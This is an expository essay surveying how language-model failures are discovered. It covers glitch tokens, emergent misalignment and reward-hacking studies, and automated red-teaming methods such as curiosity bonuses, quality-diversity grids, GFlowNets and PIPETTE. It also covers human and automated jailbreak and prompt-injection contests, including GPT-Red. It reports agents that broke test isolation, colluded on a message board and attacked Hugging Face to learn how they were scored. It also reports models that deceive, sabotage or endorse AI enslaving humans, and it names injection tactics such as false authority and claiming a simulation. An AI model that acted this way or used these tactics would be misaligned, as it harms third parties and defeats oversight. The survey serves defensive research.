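In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that some language models could not repeat certain harmless words, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a long list of numbers. Rumbelow and Watkins found the failure by accident while grouping tokens with similar numbers as part of research into how models represent ideas.

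Researchers noticed some very strange tokens, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", close to the centre of the whole set of tokens. When they asked one model to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". Other tokens produced evasions or insults. The likely explanation is that several of the strings were the usernames of people who had posted thousands of times in a Reddit forum devoted to counting. The usernames were common enough in one collection of text to get their own tokens, but rare or absent in the text from which the models then learned, so the models had hardly any information about what these tokens meant.

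The main problem here was the lack of a probe, since few testers would think to ask a model to repeat a stranger's username. A judge screening for harmful content would also have passed the answer "distribute", although a simple check that the output matched the input would have caught it.

A scanner could easily have asked about every token in the models' vocabulary. There were 50,257, so at one request per second it would have taken 14 hours. The researchers found the odd tokens by luck, but only because they had the expertise to examine the model's internal numbers. Creativity probably played a smaller part, because asking the model about the tokens was an obvious next step once they had seen them, though plenty of people would have deleted them as noise.

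### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice to a bored user. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did.

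The discovery came out of a different project, in which some of the same researchers were testing whether models could describe habits they had picked up in training, such as writing insecure code. The researchers noticed that the model's answers about other things had changed too, and ran controls. In one, the users in the training examples said they needed the insecure code for a security class. The broader misbehaviour didn't appear even though the code was the same, so the code alone could not explain the effect.

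An ordinary scan could easily have missed this. The model still refused most openly harmful requests, so it would have scored fairly well against a library of jailbreaks. The scan needed someone with a reason to ask a coding assistant what it wished for or whom it would invite to dinner. Grading the answers was less of a problem, because another language model could identify the bad ones when the researchers used it as a judge. The researchers also trained a version that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Ordinary questions would not expose that behaviour unless they happened to include the trigger.

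Betley and colleagues had the right model by luck and asked it irrelevant questions out of curiosity. Expertise helped most afterwards, in designing the controls, and didn't help much in predicting the result. Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible findings that included the real ones. Owain Evans, a member of the team, reported that those researchers found the real ones very surprising.

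Later work suggested that the failure was not specific to insecure code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reported it in models trained on bad medical advice. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to deceive and sabotage. Safety training with chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent. A scanner that only chats with such a model would miss the problem, even with a good judge, because the model misbehaves in a setting the scanner doesn't test.

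### The agents' message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. In its report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

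The test measured hacking skill, and a judge that scores each agent's task separately isn't set up to check whether the agents are communicating. The failure required many agents and a way for them to exchange messages, so no prompt, however inventive, could have revealed it in a sealed test of one agent.

The incident also suggests that a test can provoke failures as well as hide them, which complicates the idea that models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. These agents were apparently trying to score well, and this seems to have encouraged the attack.

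This barely counts as a creative discovery, because the agents had already broken into another company's systems by the time METR investigated. Reconstructing what more than a thousand agents had done, and why, took expertise. A tester might have found the failure earlier by asking whether the agents were really isolated, which is an ordinary question in computer security.

### What a scanner can do afterwards

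Defenders of scanners can reply, and they are largely correct, that each of these failures can be added to a scanner once somebody has described it. garak has had a probe for glitch tokens for years, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) automated the search for similar tokens in many models. A developer can put the questions from *Emergent Misalignment* to every newly trained model. A company that tests groups of agents can check for messages between them. The people who maintain garak ask anyone who wants a new vulnerability added to send a description and some example prompts. They also tell users to expect the same model's scores to fall gradually as the library grows to cover more ways of failing, even though the model hasn't become worse.

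So scanners mostly fall short at discovering a failure for the first time. Turning that discovery into a lasting test is a separate skill, because copying the original example isn't enough. A list of the original glitch tokens is of little use for a model with a different vocabulary, but asking a model to repeat every token in its own vocabulary works for any model. The message board is harder to generalise. A check for message boards won't catch agents that leave notes for each other in file names. A check for any unexplained communication might, but agents also name files for ordinary reasons, so somebody has to decide which names are suspicious.

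## Can a search algorithm be made to look for the unexpected?

Scanners mostly replay or adapt attacks that people have already described. Researchers have also trained language models to invent attacks, and much of the work since 2022 has gone into stopping these models from repeating the same attack.

Most of these systems run the same loop. An attacker model writes an input, a judge scores the target's response, and the researchers use the scores to adjust the attacker. They usually do this by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever got a high score. The systems differ mainly in what gets a high score.

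### Rewarding success alone

Perez and colleagues tried the simplest design in 2022, when they used one language model to find questions that would make a chatbot say something offensive. Let x be a question, y the chatbot's reply, and r(x, y) a reward that rises with the probability, according to a classifier, that the reply is offensive. Training pushes the attacker towards the highest value of

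(1 − α) × E[r(x, y)] − α × KL

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker's word choices have moved from those of the model it started as. The researchers subtracted it, weighted by α, to keep the attacker from asking only a single question.

Before using reinforcement learning, the researchers had a model continue a list of questions to ask someone. Of the half a million questions it produced, 3.7% got an offensive reply. With reinforcement learning and the weakest penalty (α = 0.3), more than 40% of questions got one, but 78% of those contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

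The questions became so alike because the attacker was rewarded for success alone. Suppose an attacker has three ways of getting the shop's bot to name a murderer. A crossword clue works 60% of the time, a translation exercise 50%, and a request for the murderer's farewell letter 40%. An attacker that uses each equally often succeeds 50% of the time, while one that uses only the crossword clue succeeds 60% of the time, so the reward favours dropping the other two. Even when two tricks work equally well, the attacker may abandon one, because training reinforces whichever happens to succeed more often early on, and the attacker then tries the other less and less.

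Mode collapse is the tendency of a trained generator to settle on a few kinds of output that earn reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, note that it often leaves an attacker that writes a single prompt. When Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, removed the variety term from their attacker's reward, it collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts, including one that was little more than "would you" repeated. A stronger KL penalty helps only by keeping the attacker close to the original model, which is a drawback if that model was bad at attacking.

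### Measuring the narrowing

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed this process update by update. The attacker, a fairly small open model, earned 1 for a successful attack and 0 for anything else. After every two rounds of attacker training, the defender also trained on the successful attacks, learning to refuse them. Tava then had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests that it had not trained on, and calculated Attack Diversity Retention:

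ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) ÷ Σ d_b(0)

Here d_b(u) is the average distance between the attacks for request b after u updates, d_b(0) is the same average for the untrained attacker, and both sums run over the requests. The distances come from an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and grows as their directions diverge. An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were before training.

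In the final check, the three runs had ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while the share of requests for which the first attack worked against the original defender had risen from 4% or less to 85%, 58% and 77%. In two of the runs the spread rose before it fell, in one of them to 1.66 times its starting value. Anyone who had checked only at that point would have concluded that training made the attacker more inventive.

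The kinds of attack changed too. Requests framed as fiction or as a hypothetical made up 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. But the runs differed a lot. The first ended with 79% of its successes in that one family, while the third divided most of its successes among four families, with 17% to 32% in each. Their ADRs at that point were almost the same, 0.64 and 0.62. ADR therefore can't tell an attacker with one technique from an attacker with four. (A program sorted the attacks into families by text similarity, so the shares are themselves approximate.)

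The study is small, with all three runs using the same 26 requests. Tava stopped the runs early, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that the spread had fallen below the chosen threshold, and did not use the held-out test sets. Two of the attackers also came to write much longer attacks, and longer texts tend to score as more alike. A comparison that allowed for length gave 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, which is still a loss of variety, but a smaller one. More importantly, Tava ran no comparison with a different reward or an unchanging defender, so although success rose while variety fell, the runs do not show how much of the fall came from rewarding success alone.

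### Paying for novelty

An obvious remedy is to pay the attacker for doing something new. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, borrowed the idea from research on robots and video games, where a bonus for unfamiliar situations encourages a program to explore. Their attacker maximises the average of

R(y) − β × KL − λ₀ × log π(x) + λ₁ × B₁(x) + λ₂ × B₂(x)

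R(y) is the harmfulness of the response, and β and the λs are weights. π(x) is the probability with which the attacker writes x, so the third term rewards unlikely text and keeps the attacker somewhat random. The last two terms reward novelty. B₁ is higher when x shares fewer short sequences of words with the attacks written so far, and B₂ is higher when the embedding of x is less similar to the embeddings of those attacks.

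Novelty bonuses shrink with repetition. Suppose the crossword clue still succeeds 60% of the time but now earns a bonus of only 0.05, because the attacker has written hundreds of them. A translation exercise succeeds 50% of the time and earns a bonus of 0.2 because it is new. The translation exercise is now worth 0.7 and the crossword clue 0.65, so the attacker switches to translation exercises. Later, the bonus for translation exercises shrinks too.

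In experiments on small models, Hong and colleagues' method produced more varied attacks than rewarding success alone, and these drew about as many toxic responses or more. The method also drew toxic responses from a version of LLaMA2 that its developer had trained heavily to avoid them.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, divided the problem in two. A language model first proposes many different goals for attacks, along with criteria for judging each one. The attacker then trains to achieve a given goal in ways that differ from its previous attempts. It often found at least one successful attack for each goal. For comparison, the team also reproduced the curiosity method, checking each new attack only against the last ten batches. An attacker trained this way could in principle repeat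 an old attack once the earlier copies had dropped out of that window.

A more basic weakness of a bonus based on text is that it can reward the same attack in different words. For example, one message to the shop's bot might read "I'm the regional manager, refund my kettle", and another might be a formal letter from an auditor in Lisbon about a toaster. The messages share almost no words and their embeddings may be far apart, but both rely on false authority. The attacker can keep earning novelty bonuses by naming a different product each time.

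### Filling a grid

Quality-diversity search instead keeps the best example found in each of many categories, so an attack is compared only with others in the same category. The usual version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. *Rainbow Teaming*, by Samvelyan and colleagues, applied it to language models in 2024, using a grid of topics and attack styles.

In each round, the algorithm picks an attack from the grid, changes it (usually by having a language model rewrite it), tests the new version and works out which cell it belongs to. If that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring attack, the new version goes in. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.

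The shop could use a grid with two failures (revealing an ending and giving an undeserved refund) and three styles (translation, role play and sob story), which makes six cells. A judge scores each message from 0 to 1.

| Step | New message | Cell | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks in Portuguese who did it | Ending, translation | 0.30 | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | Says the kettle traumatised a parrot | Refund, sob story | 0.60 | Fills an empty cell |
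| 3 | Wants the last page put into Portuguese | Ending, translation | 0.50 | Replaces message 1 |
| 4 | Has the bot play a retired detective | Ending, role play | 0.20 | Fills an empty cell |
| 5 | Says the kettle upset a cat | Refund, sob story | 0.55 | Discarded |
| 6 | Turns the detective into a generous shopkeeper | Refund, role play | 0.90 | Fills an empty cell |

Four of the six cells are now full, so coverage is 67%. The QD-Score, which adds up the scores in the grid, is 0.50 + 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.90 = 2.20. Message 4 scored lowest of the six messages, and a search for the highest score would probably have discarded it. It stayed in the grid because nothing else was in its cell, and rewriting it produced the best message.

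Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combined the grid with reinforcement learning. They used 14 categories of risk and 11 styles, or 154 cells, and divided the styles among four attacker models. Each attacker receives a category c and a style s, and its reward is the average of

p(c | x, y) × p(s | x) × r(x, y)

The first two factors are judge models' estimates of the probability that the attack fits the requested category and the requested style. The third is the harmfulness of the response. An attack that scores 0.9 on all three earns 0.73. If its style score is 0.2 instead, it earns 0.16. An attacker that uses the same trick for every request therefore earns very little.

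This method filled between 96% and 98% of the cells on three target models, compared with 40% to 66% for *Rainbow Teaming*. But a filled cell does not always hold a good attack. On the target Gemma-2-9B, the method covered 98% of the grid but had a QD-Score of 93.9 out of a possible 154, or about 0.61 per cell. The method still did best when another language model relabelled the styles, but the comparison used the same grid that its attackers had been trained to fill. Wang, Xue and colleagues concede that other lists of styles are possible and leave the effect of changing them to future work.

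### Sampling in proportion to reward

A grid needs categories. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, get variety without them by changing what the attacker aims for. Instead of writing the highest-scoring attack as often as possible, it should write each attack in proportion to its reward:

π(x) = R(x) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the shop's three tricks have rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, then Z is 1.5 and the attacker should use them 40%, 33% and 27% of the time. It then succeeds about 51% of the time, compared with 60% if it used only the best trick, but it keeps using all three.

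Lee, Kim and colleagues were the first to use GFlowNets for red teaming. The difficulty is Z, because nobody can add up the rewards of every text a model might write. Their method has to estimate Z during training, and a bad estimate can cause the very collapse that it is supposed to prevent. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid the estimate by comparing attacks in pairs. For two attacks x₁ and x₂, training reduces

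[log(π(x₁) ÷ π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁) ÷ R(x₂))]²

Z cancels out. The expression is zero when an attack with twice the reward is also twice as likely, and if that holds for every pair, the attacker samples attacks in proportion to their reward. The method also ignores pairs whose rewards differ too little to be meaningful.

Kwon and colleagues had each design produce 1,024 attacks on a small model. They then grouped successful attacks with similar embeddings and counted the groups.

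| Design | Share of attempts that worked | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Success alone | 92% | 3 |
| Success plus curiosity bonus | 37% | 4 |
| Grid (*Rainbow Teaming*) | 66% | 33 |
| Original GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

The curiosity bonus does much worse here than in its inventors' experiments. This may be partly because Hong and colleagues counted everything their attacker wrote during training, whereas Kwon and colleagues sampled from the attacker at the end. An attacker that keeps switching tricks could use many over the course of training but only a few at any one time.

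*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, also increased both the variety and the success rate of attacks. It started from a model trained only to imitate example attacks. Adding GFlowNet training and a final smoothing step raised the share of successful attacks from 8% to 79% and lowered their average similarity from 0.62 to 0.54, though Ozcam and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks were still much alike.

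Proportional sampling has its own bias towards techniques that can be worded in many ways, because the formula applies to individual texts rather than to techniques. Suppose false authority can take 1,000 different wordings and the photographed receipt only ten, and every wording earns a reward of 0.5. The attacker should then spend about 99% of its attempts on false authority. It should still try the receipt, but someone who wants to know about that technique may have to wait through many attempts.

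The judge matters even more. When Kwon and colleagues used the raw reward, neither their version nor the original found any successful attacks. The classifier gave middling harmfulness scores to some gibberish, so the attackers learned to write gibberish. The team had to add a filter that rejects text containing very improbable words.

### Counting techniques instead of words

Most of these comparisons measure variety by the distance between texts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, did the same on a larger scale with a toolkit of 37 attack methods. For n successful attacks with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, their diversity score is the average cosine distance over all pairs:

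Diversity = 2 ÷ (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))

Against GPT-5.2, the highest scores were 0.820 for EvoSynth, 0.795 for X-Teaming and 0.787 for PAIR. The first two use several models working together, and PAIR has one model repeatedly revise an attack. CipherChat, which puts requests into cipher, scored 0.055. *Rainbow Teaming*, which is designed to produce variety, scored close to zero, but it succeeded on only 0.5% of the requests, so there was almost nothing to compare.

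More varied methods did not succeed more often. Mousetrap, which wraps requests in layers of logic, succeeded on 97.5% of requests with a diversity score of only 0.174, while the more varied TreeAttack succeeded on 11%. A high diversity score also doesn't necessarily mean that a method used many techniques. The successful attacks had different goals, so a method that applied one trick to a hundred different requests would score somewhat higher just because the requests differed. Tava's measure avoids this problem by comparing only attacks that share a goal.

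In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this kind of variety helps a defender. They used two existing attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack an agent built on the small model Qwen3-4B with prompt injections. PISmith hijacked the agent on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. They then trained one copy of the model to resist the 7,132 successful injections from PISmith and another to resist the 4,282 from RL-Hammer. They tried three new attacks on both copies, using 40 tasks from a different test.

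The copy with more training examples was easier to hijack. The most effective new attack worked on 19 of the 40 tasks for the PISmith copy and on 11 for the RL-Hammer copy. The researchers picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so they don't represent everyday use (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

He and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model and another training method, and the result went the same way in three of the four setups. But the gap was only one or two tasks out of 40 in every setup except the original, so most of the evidence that more successes can produce a weaker defence comes from a single pair of numbers. It is safer to conclude that a larger collection of successful attacks brought no clear benefit.

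He and colleagues suspect that both tools kept applying a few techniques to more and more tasks. RL-Hammer has bonuses for text distance, and its developers had reported that it earned them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith, the tool that gave the weaker defence, instead has a bonus for randomness, which shrinks once its attacks are working well. So the experiment doesn't show that text-distance bonuses in particular caused the difference. Neither tool's bonuses depend on whether the technique is new.

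PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, tries to reward exactly that. Each time an attack succeeds, a language model writes a short explanation of how it diverted the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. One explanation might be "pretends that the user's task is already finished". An embedding model turns the explanations into vectors, the columns of a matrix X. The system then looks for a much smaller set of building blocks, the dictionary D, that minimises

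½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

Γ records how much of each building block goes into each explanation. The first term is small when the building blocks reproduce the explanations accurately, and the second is small when each explanation uses only a few blocks. Minimising the two together favours a short list of techniques that combine to account for everything found so far.

When a new attack succeeds, the system finds the building blocks closest to its explanation. Another language model rates from 1 to 5 how fully they account for the attack, and the system converts the rating into an Explainability Score, ES, between 0 and 1. The bonus is

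success × (1 − ES)

where success is 1 or 0. Suppose the dictionary already contains the false claim that a task is finished. A toaster review that makes this claim in fresh words gets a 5, so ES is 1 and the bonus is 0. A review that does something largely unfamiliar might get a 2, which makes ES 0.25 and the bonus 0.75. An unfamiliar attack that fails gets nothing, so the attacker can't profit from mere strangeness. The system rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals and keeps the old entries, which stops the attacker from cycling back to techniques it used earlier.

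PIPETTE's attacker hijacked the agent on 70.54% of the practice tasks, slightly more than PISmith. After a copy of Qwen3-4B was trained on PIPETTE's attacks by the same method as before, the best of the new attacks succeeded against it on 8 of the 40 tasks, compared with the earlier 19 and 11. Training on PIPETTE's attacks produced the strongest defence in all four setups, but there were also more of them, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. Kwon and colleagues saw a similar pattern with jailbreaks. In their tests, 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still worked on a model trained to refuse the original GFlowNet's, while almost none of the original's worked on a model trained on Stable-GFlowNet's.

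### Who chooses the categories?

Sceptics can object that all these algorithms are limited to the axes and the judge they are given. This is true of a grid, because its cells are fixed before the search starts. Wang, Xue and colleagues covered 98% of a list they had written beforehand. The shop's six-cell grid has no row for the split refund, so a search could fill every cell without finding it.

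PIPETTE partly answers the objection, because it builds its dictionary of techniques from the attacks instead of starting with a list written in advance. The attacker gets a higher reward for finding something the dictionary can't explain. But PIPETTE looks for new techniques for a known failure. An attack counts only if the agent carries out the planted instruction, so PIPETTE would record a failed attack if an injection made the agent do something strange that nobody had asked for.

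The system of Beutel, Xiao and colleagues goes further because a language model proposes both the goals and the criteria for judging them. It could in principle propose "the bot avoids asking a human for approval" and write a test for it. Whether it would do so depends on the range of goals the model generates.

Auditing agents leave even more to the model. Petri, which Anthropic released as free software in 2025, starts from a short written instruction, such as "find out whether a shop's bot respects the limits on its authority". An auditor model then invents a situation, plays the customer, and makes up the results of any tools the bot uses. It can also go back and try a different approach. Another model reads the transcript and scores it for bad behaviour. The auditor could easily play the honest customer and reach the split refund without attacking anyone. But a person has told it to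 test limits on authority, and the scores cover the kinds of behaviour that somebody has listed.

If models supply the categories, the variety of their ideas matters. Jiang, Chai and colleagues found in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that language models repeat themselves on open-ended requests and also give answers similar to one another's. When the researchers asked models from different developers for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and many of the others to a weaver. Using five companies' models to propose failures may therefore produce far fewer than five times as many ideas as one company's would. This is an inference from creative writing, though, and a model that works from a particular shop's records has more information to draw on than one given only an open-ended request. Giving the model different personas may also help.

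The judge probably limits the search more than the categories do, because a search can produce a failure that its judge doesn't detect. In an older study, Perez and colleagues checked the chatbot's answers to half a million questions for offensive replies, then checked the same answers for any run of 13 words that also appeared in its training data. The second check found 1,709 replies that repeated training text, some of it from a user's blog post, even though the questions had nothing to do with leaks.

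The researchers also sorted about 18,000 questions that had drawn offensive replies into 100 groups by similarity and read examples from them. One group showed that the chatbot readily went along with a dubious premise, such as a day without rules or consequences. Nobody had listed that weakness beforehand. An algorithm formed the groups, but people recognised what the questions had in common and why it mattered.

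Asking the judge a broader question would also widen the search, but this is risky with reinforcement learning, because the attacker learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly marks as a failure, as Kwon and colleagues' attackers did with gibberish. PIPETTE's score for unexplained attacks might be a better starting point if a team applied it to every transcript and had people read the ones that the dictionary explained worst. But He and colleagues calculate the score only for attacks that worked, so the split refund, which would count as a normal transaction, would never reach the dictionary.

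## Do people still find what the best automated attackers miss?

In 2024, people were much better than automated attackers at getting protected language models to misbehave. In the most recent comparisons, as of autumn 2026, the best automated attackers did better than people. But all of these comparisons gave both sides a goal, such as getting an agent to leak a password, so they can't show whether people or automated attackers are more likely to notice a kind of failure that nobody has described yet.

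### Experienced testers in 2024

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that people had a large lead over six automated attacks. Both tried to get 240 kinds of harmful answer out of a small model, Llama 3 8B, protected by one of four defences. Most of the human testers had tested at least three leading language models before those models were released.

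Each tester had 30 minutes per request. If the first tester got only part of a harmful answer, a second tester started over, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. The table shows the share of the 240 requests for which an attack worked.

| Defence | People | Best single automated attack | All automated attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
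| DeRTa | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

(The automated figures for Cygnet come from an earlier paper by its developers, who used a different set-up.)

The people could hold a conversation with the model, whereas the automated attacks sent a single message. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, so much of the human lead may have come from being able to send more messages. Crescendo, an automated attack that works over several turns, already existed, but its code was not yet available. However, two of the automated attacks could use the model's internal numbers, which the people never saw. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that people are better.

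The study also wasn't designed to find new techniques. For each successful attack, the tester picked the main tactic from a list of seven that their company, Scale AI, had built up over dozens of commercial projects. The categories are broad ("request framing" covers fiction, urgency and emotional appeals), so some attacks may have been more original than their labels suggest. But the study shows only that experienced people using familiar kinds of tactics could do better than the automated attacks of the time.

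### People who wrote scripts

A later study appeared to show the opposite. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges from Crucible, a website where the security company Dreadnode invites people to extract secrets from protected AI systems. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

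In Crucible, "automated" usually means a person wrote a script. In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the user also did some sessions by hand. Crucible therefore compares people who used scripts with people who didn't, and provides little evidence about whether a machine can replace the person.

The users also chose their own method, so the study partly compares people who persisted with people who didn't. Someone who sends five messages and gives up counts as a manual failure, while someone who cares enough to write a program, and knows how, would probably have done better than average by hand as well. The labelling made this problem worse. The researchers automatically labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, and used a trained classifier and language models to help label the less obvious ones. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts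 and manual ones 8.

Users also had more reason to automate the hard challenges, which biases the comparison in the other direction. About 85% of the users who tried one database challenge automated it, and none of the few who worked by hand solved it. The data don't show how much of the 22-point gap would have remained if the researchers had assigned the methods at random.

In one session, a script attacking the database challenge failed 613 times before a request with a misspelt table name succeeded. In another, a person working by hand extracted a different secret on the twelfth attempt by presenting it as the answer to a riddle. Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6 minutes, but Mulla and colleagues point out that people don't automate puzzles they can solve in a minute.

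The researchers suggest that people should come up with the ideas and leave machines to try the variations. This is plausible, but their data don't support it very well. Cases that mixed the two methods succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones, though users may have mixed methods mainly when their first one wasn't working.

### Hundreds of people against one search

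Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. The researchers' automated attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. They also held a contest with over 500 participants.

The contest and one of the automated methods shared 29 scenarios, each combining an agent's task and a planted instruction with a particular model and defence. Together, the contestants broke all 29, while the automated method broke 20 of them (69%) with up to 800 queries on each. The method was a quality-diversity search that sorted attacks by length and diversity and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rewrite them.

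But the researchers counted a scenario as broken if any contestant succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one. This is much like giving one attacker hundreds of attempts. Suppose 300 customers try to get a murderer's name out of the shop's bot, and each independently has a 2% chance. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998, so a success doesn't show that any one customer is good at finding leaks.

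The search, by contrast, had only one run at each scenario. In the optimistic case, it had a 69% chance on every scenario, and three independent runs would break about 97% of them (1 − 0.31³ ≈ 0.97). At the other extreme, it was certain to break 20 scenarios and incapable of breaking the other nine, so more runs would not help. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Nasr and colleagues think extra runs would help significantly, because the results varied a lot from run to run.

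The gap is much smaller when the search is compared with individual people. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search did. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. The contest gave higher scores to shorter attacks, so contestants may have spent time shortening attacks that already worked.

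Pooling is still the right way to count if a company is deciding whether to hold a contest, because the company sees every attack that anyone finds. Several hundred people also bring different jobs, languages and habits, and 300 runs of one program might vary less. That variety might explain why the contestants broke the nine scenarios that the search didn't, but so might the number of people.

### The 2025 indirect prompt injection challenge

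In another contest, held at the end of 2025 on a platform owned by the AI security company Gray Swan, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The contest later served as a test for automated attackers.

Contestants wrote text to go into an email, web page or file that an agent would read. They had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, hide this from the user. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of urgent emails. The contestant had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

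Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. But contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

A few contestants had a large influence. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios and found five, four of which each came from a single person. The most widely effective one told the agent that it was in a simulation, and worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. However, the researchers grouped attacks by the similarity of their text, so their method would pick out people who reused their own wording. Attacks from several people who expressed the same idea differently might not form a group.

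### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

That comparison of models didn't include an automated attacker, but OpenAI later tested one on the same scenarios. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker, which OpenAI trained from GPT-5.5. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's main models.

GPT-Red learned by self-play, which means that the attacker and the defenders trained against each other. A typical round for prompt injection went like this:

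1. The training program chose a defender, a task for it, a harmful goal, and a place where a real attacker could plausibly put text, such as one search result.
2. GPT-Red wrote an attack, tried it on the defender, saw what happened and revised it.
3. GPT-Red submitted its final version. The program gave it no reward if it had broken the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach.
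4. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusted both models.

An attacker trained against a fixed target can keep earning rewards with the same trick. In self-play, the defender learns to resist the trick, so the attacker has to find another. The researchers ran a smaller experiment in which the attacker's success rate dropped each time the defender learned to block a strategy and recovered when the attacker found a new one.

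In early self-play runs with one defender, attackers often suffered mode collapse, repeating similar attacks, so the researchers added more defenders with different strengths. Suppose one shop's bot accepts any claim to be a manager, another follows instructions in photographed receipts, and a third gives in to sob stories. An attacker that has to beat all three does best by working out which bot it is facing. To test this, the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and tried the attacks it wrote for each one on the other eight. Some of them failed, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender's weaknesses.

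This is reasonable evidence of variety, but the researchers didn't report how many techniques GPT-Red used. They read its attacks and judged them to be diverse.

The attackers sometimes also found faults in the test. In one exercise, the developer's instructions told the model never to output emojis, symbols or pictograms, and a checking program enforced the rule. An attacker asked the model to answer in Chinese, and the checker counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues call such prompts "edge cases" and say their attackers often exploited ambiguities like this.

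### How well GPT-Red did against people

OpenAI used its own copy of the 2025 contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, none of which it had trained on, compared with 13% for people. The ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people did on average when it wrote a single attack without testing it first. It did much better when it could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still.

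The announcement describes the 13% as a share of scenarios, but the paper describes the same comparison as an average success rate. In the original contest, people broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 35% of scenarios, the smallest share for any model, so they must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of the scenarios in which they faced it. Unless OpenAI left many of those scenarios out of its copy, 13% can't be the share that the contestants broke collectively. It is probably closer to the success rate of a typical human attack.

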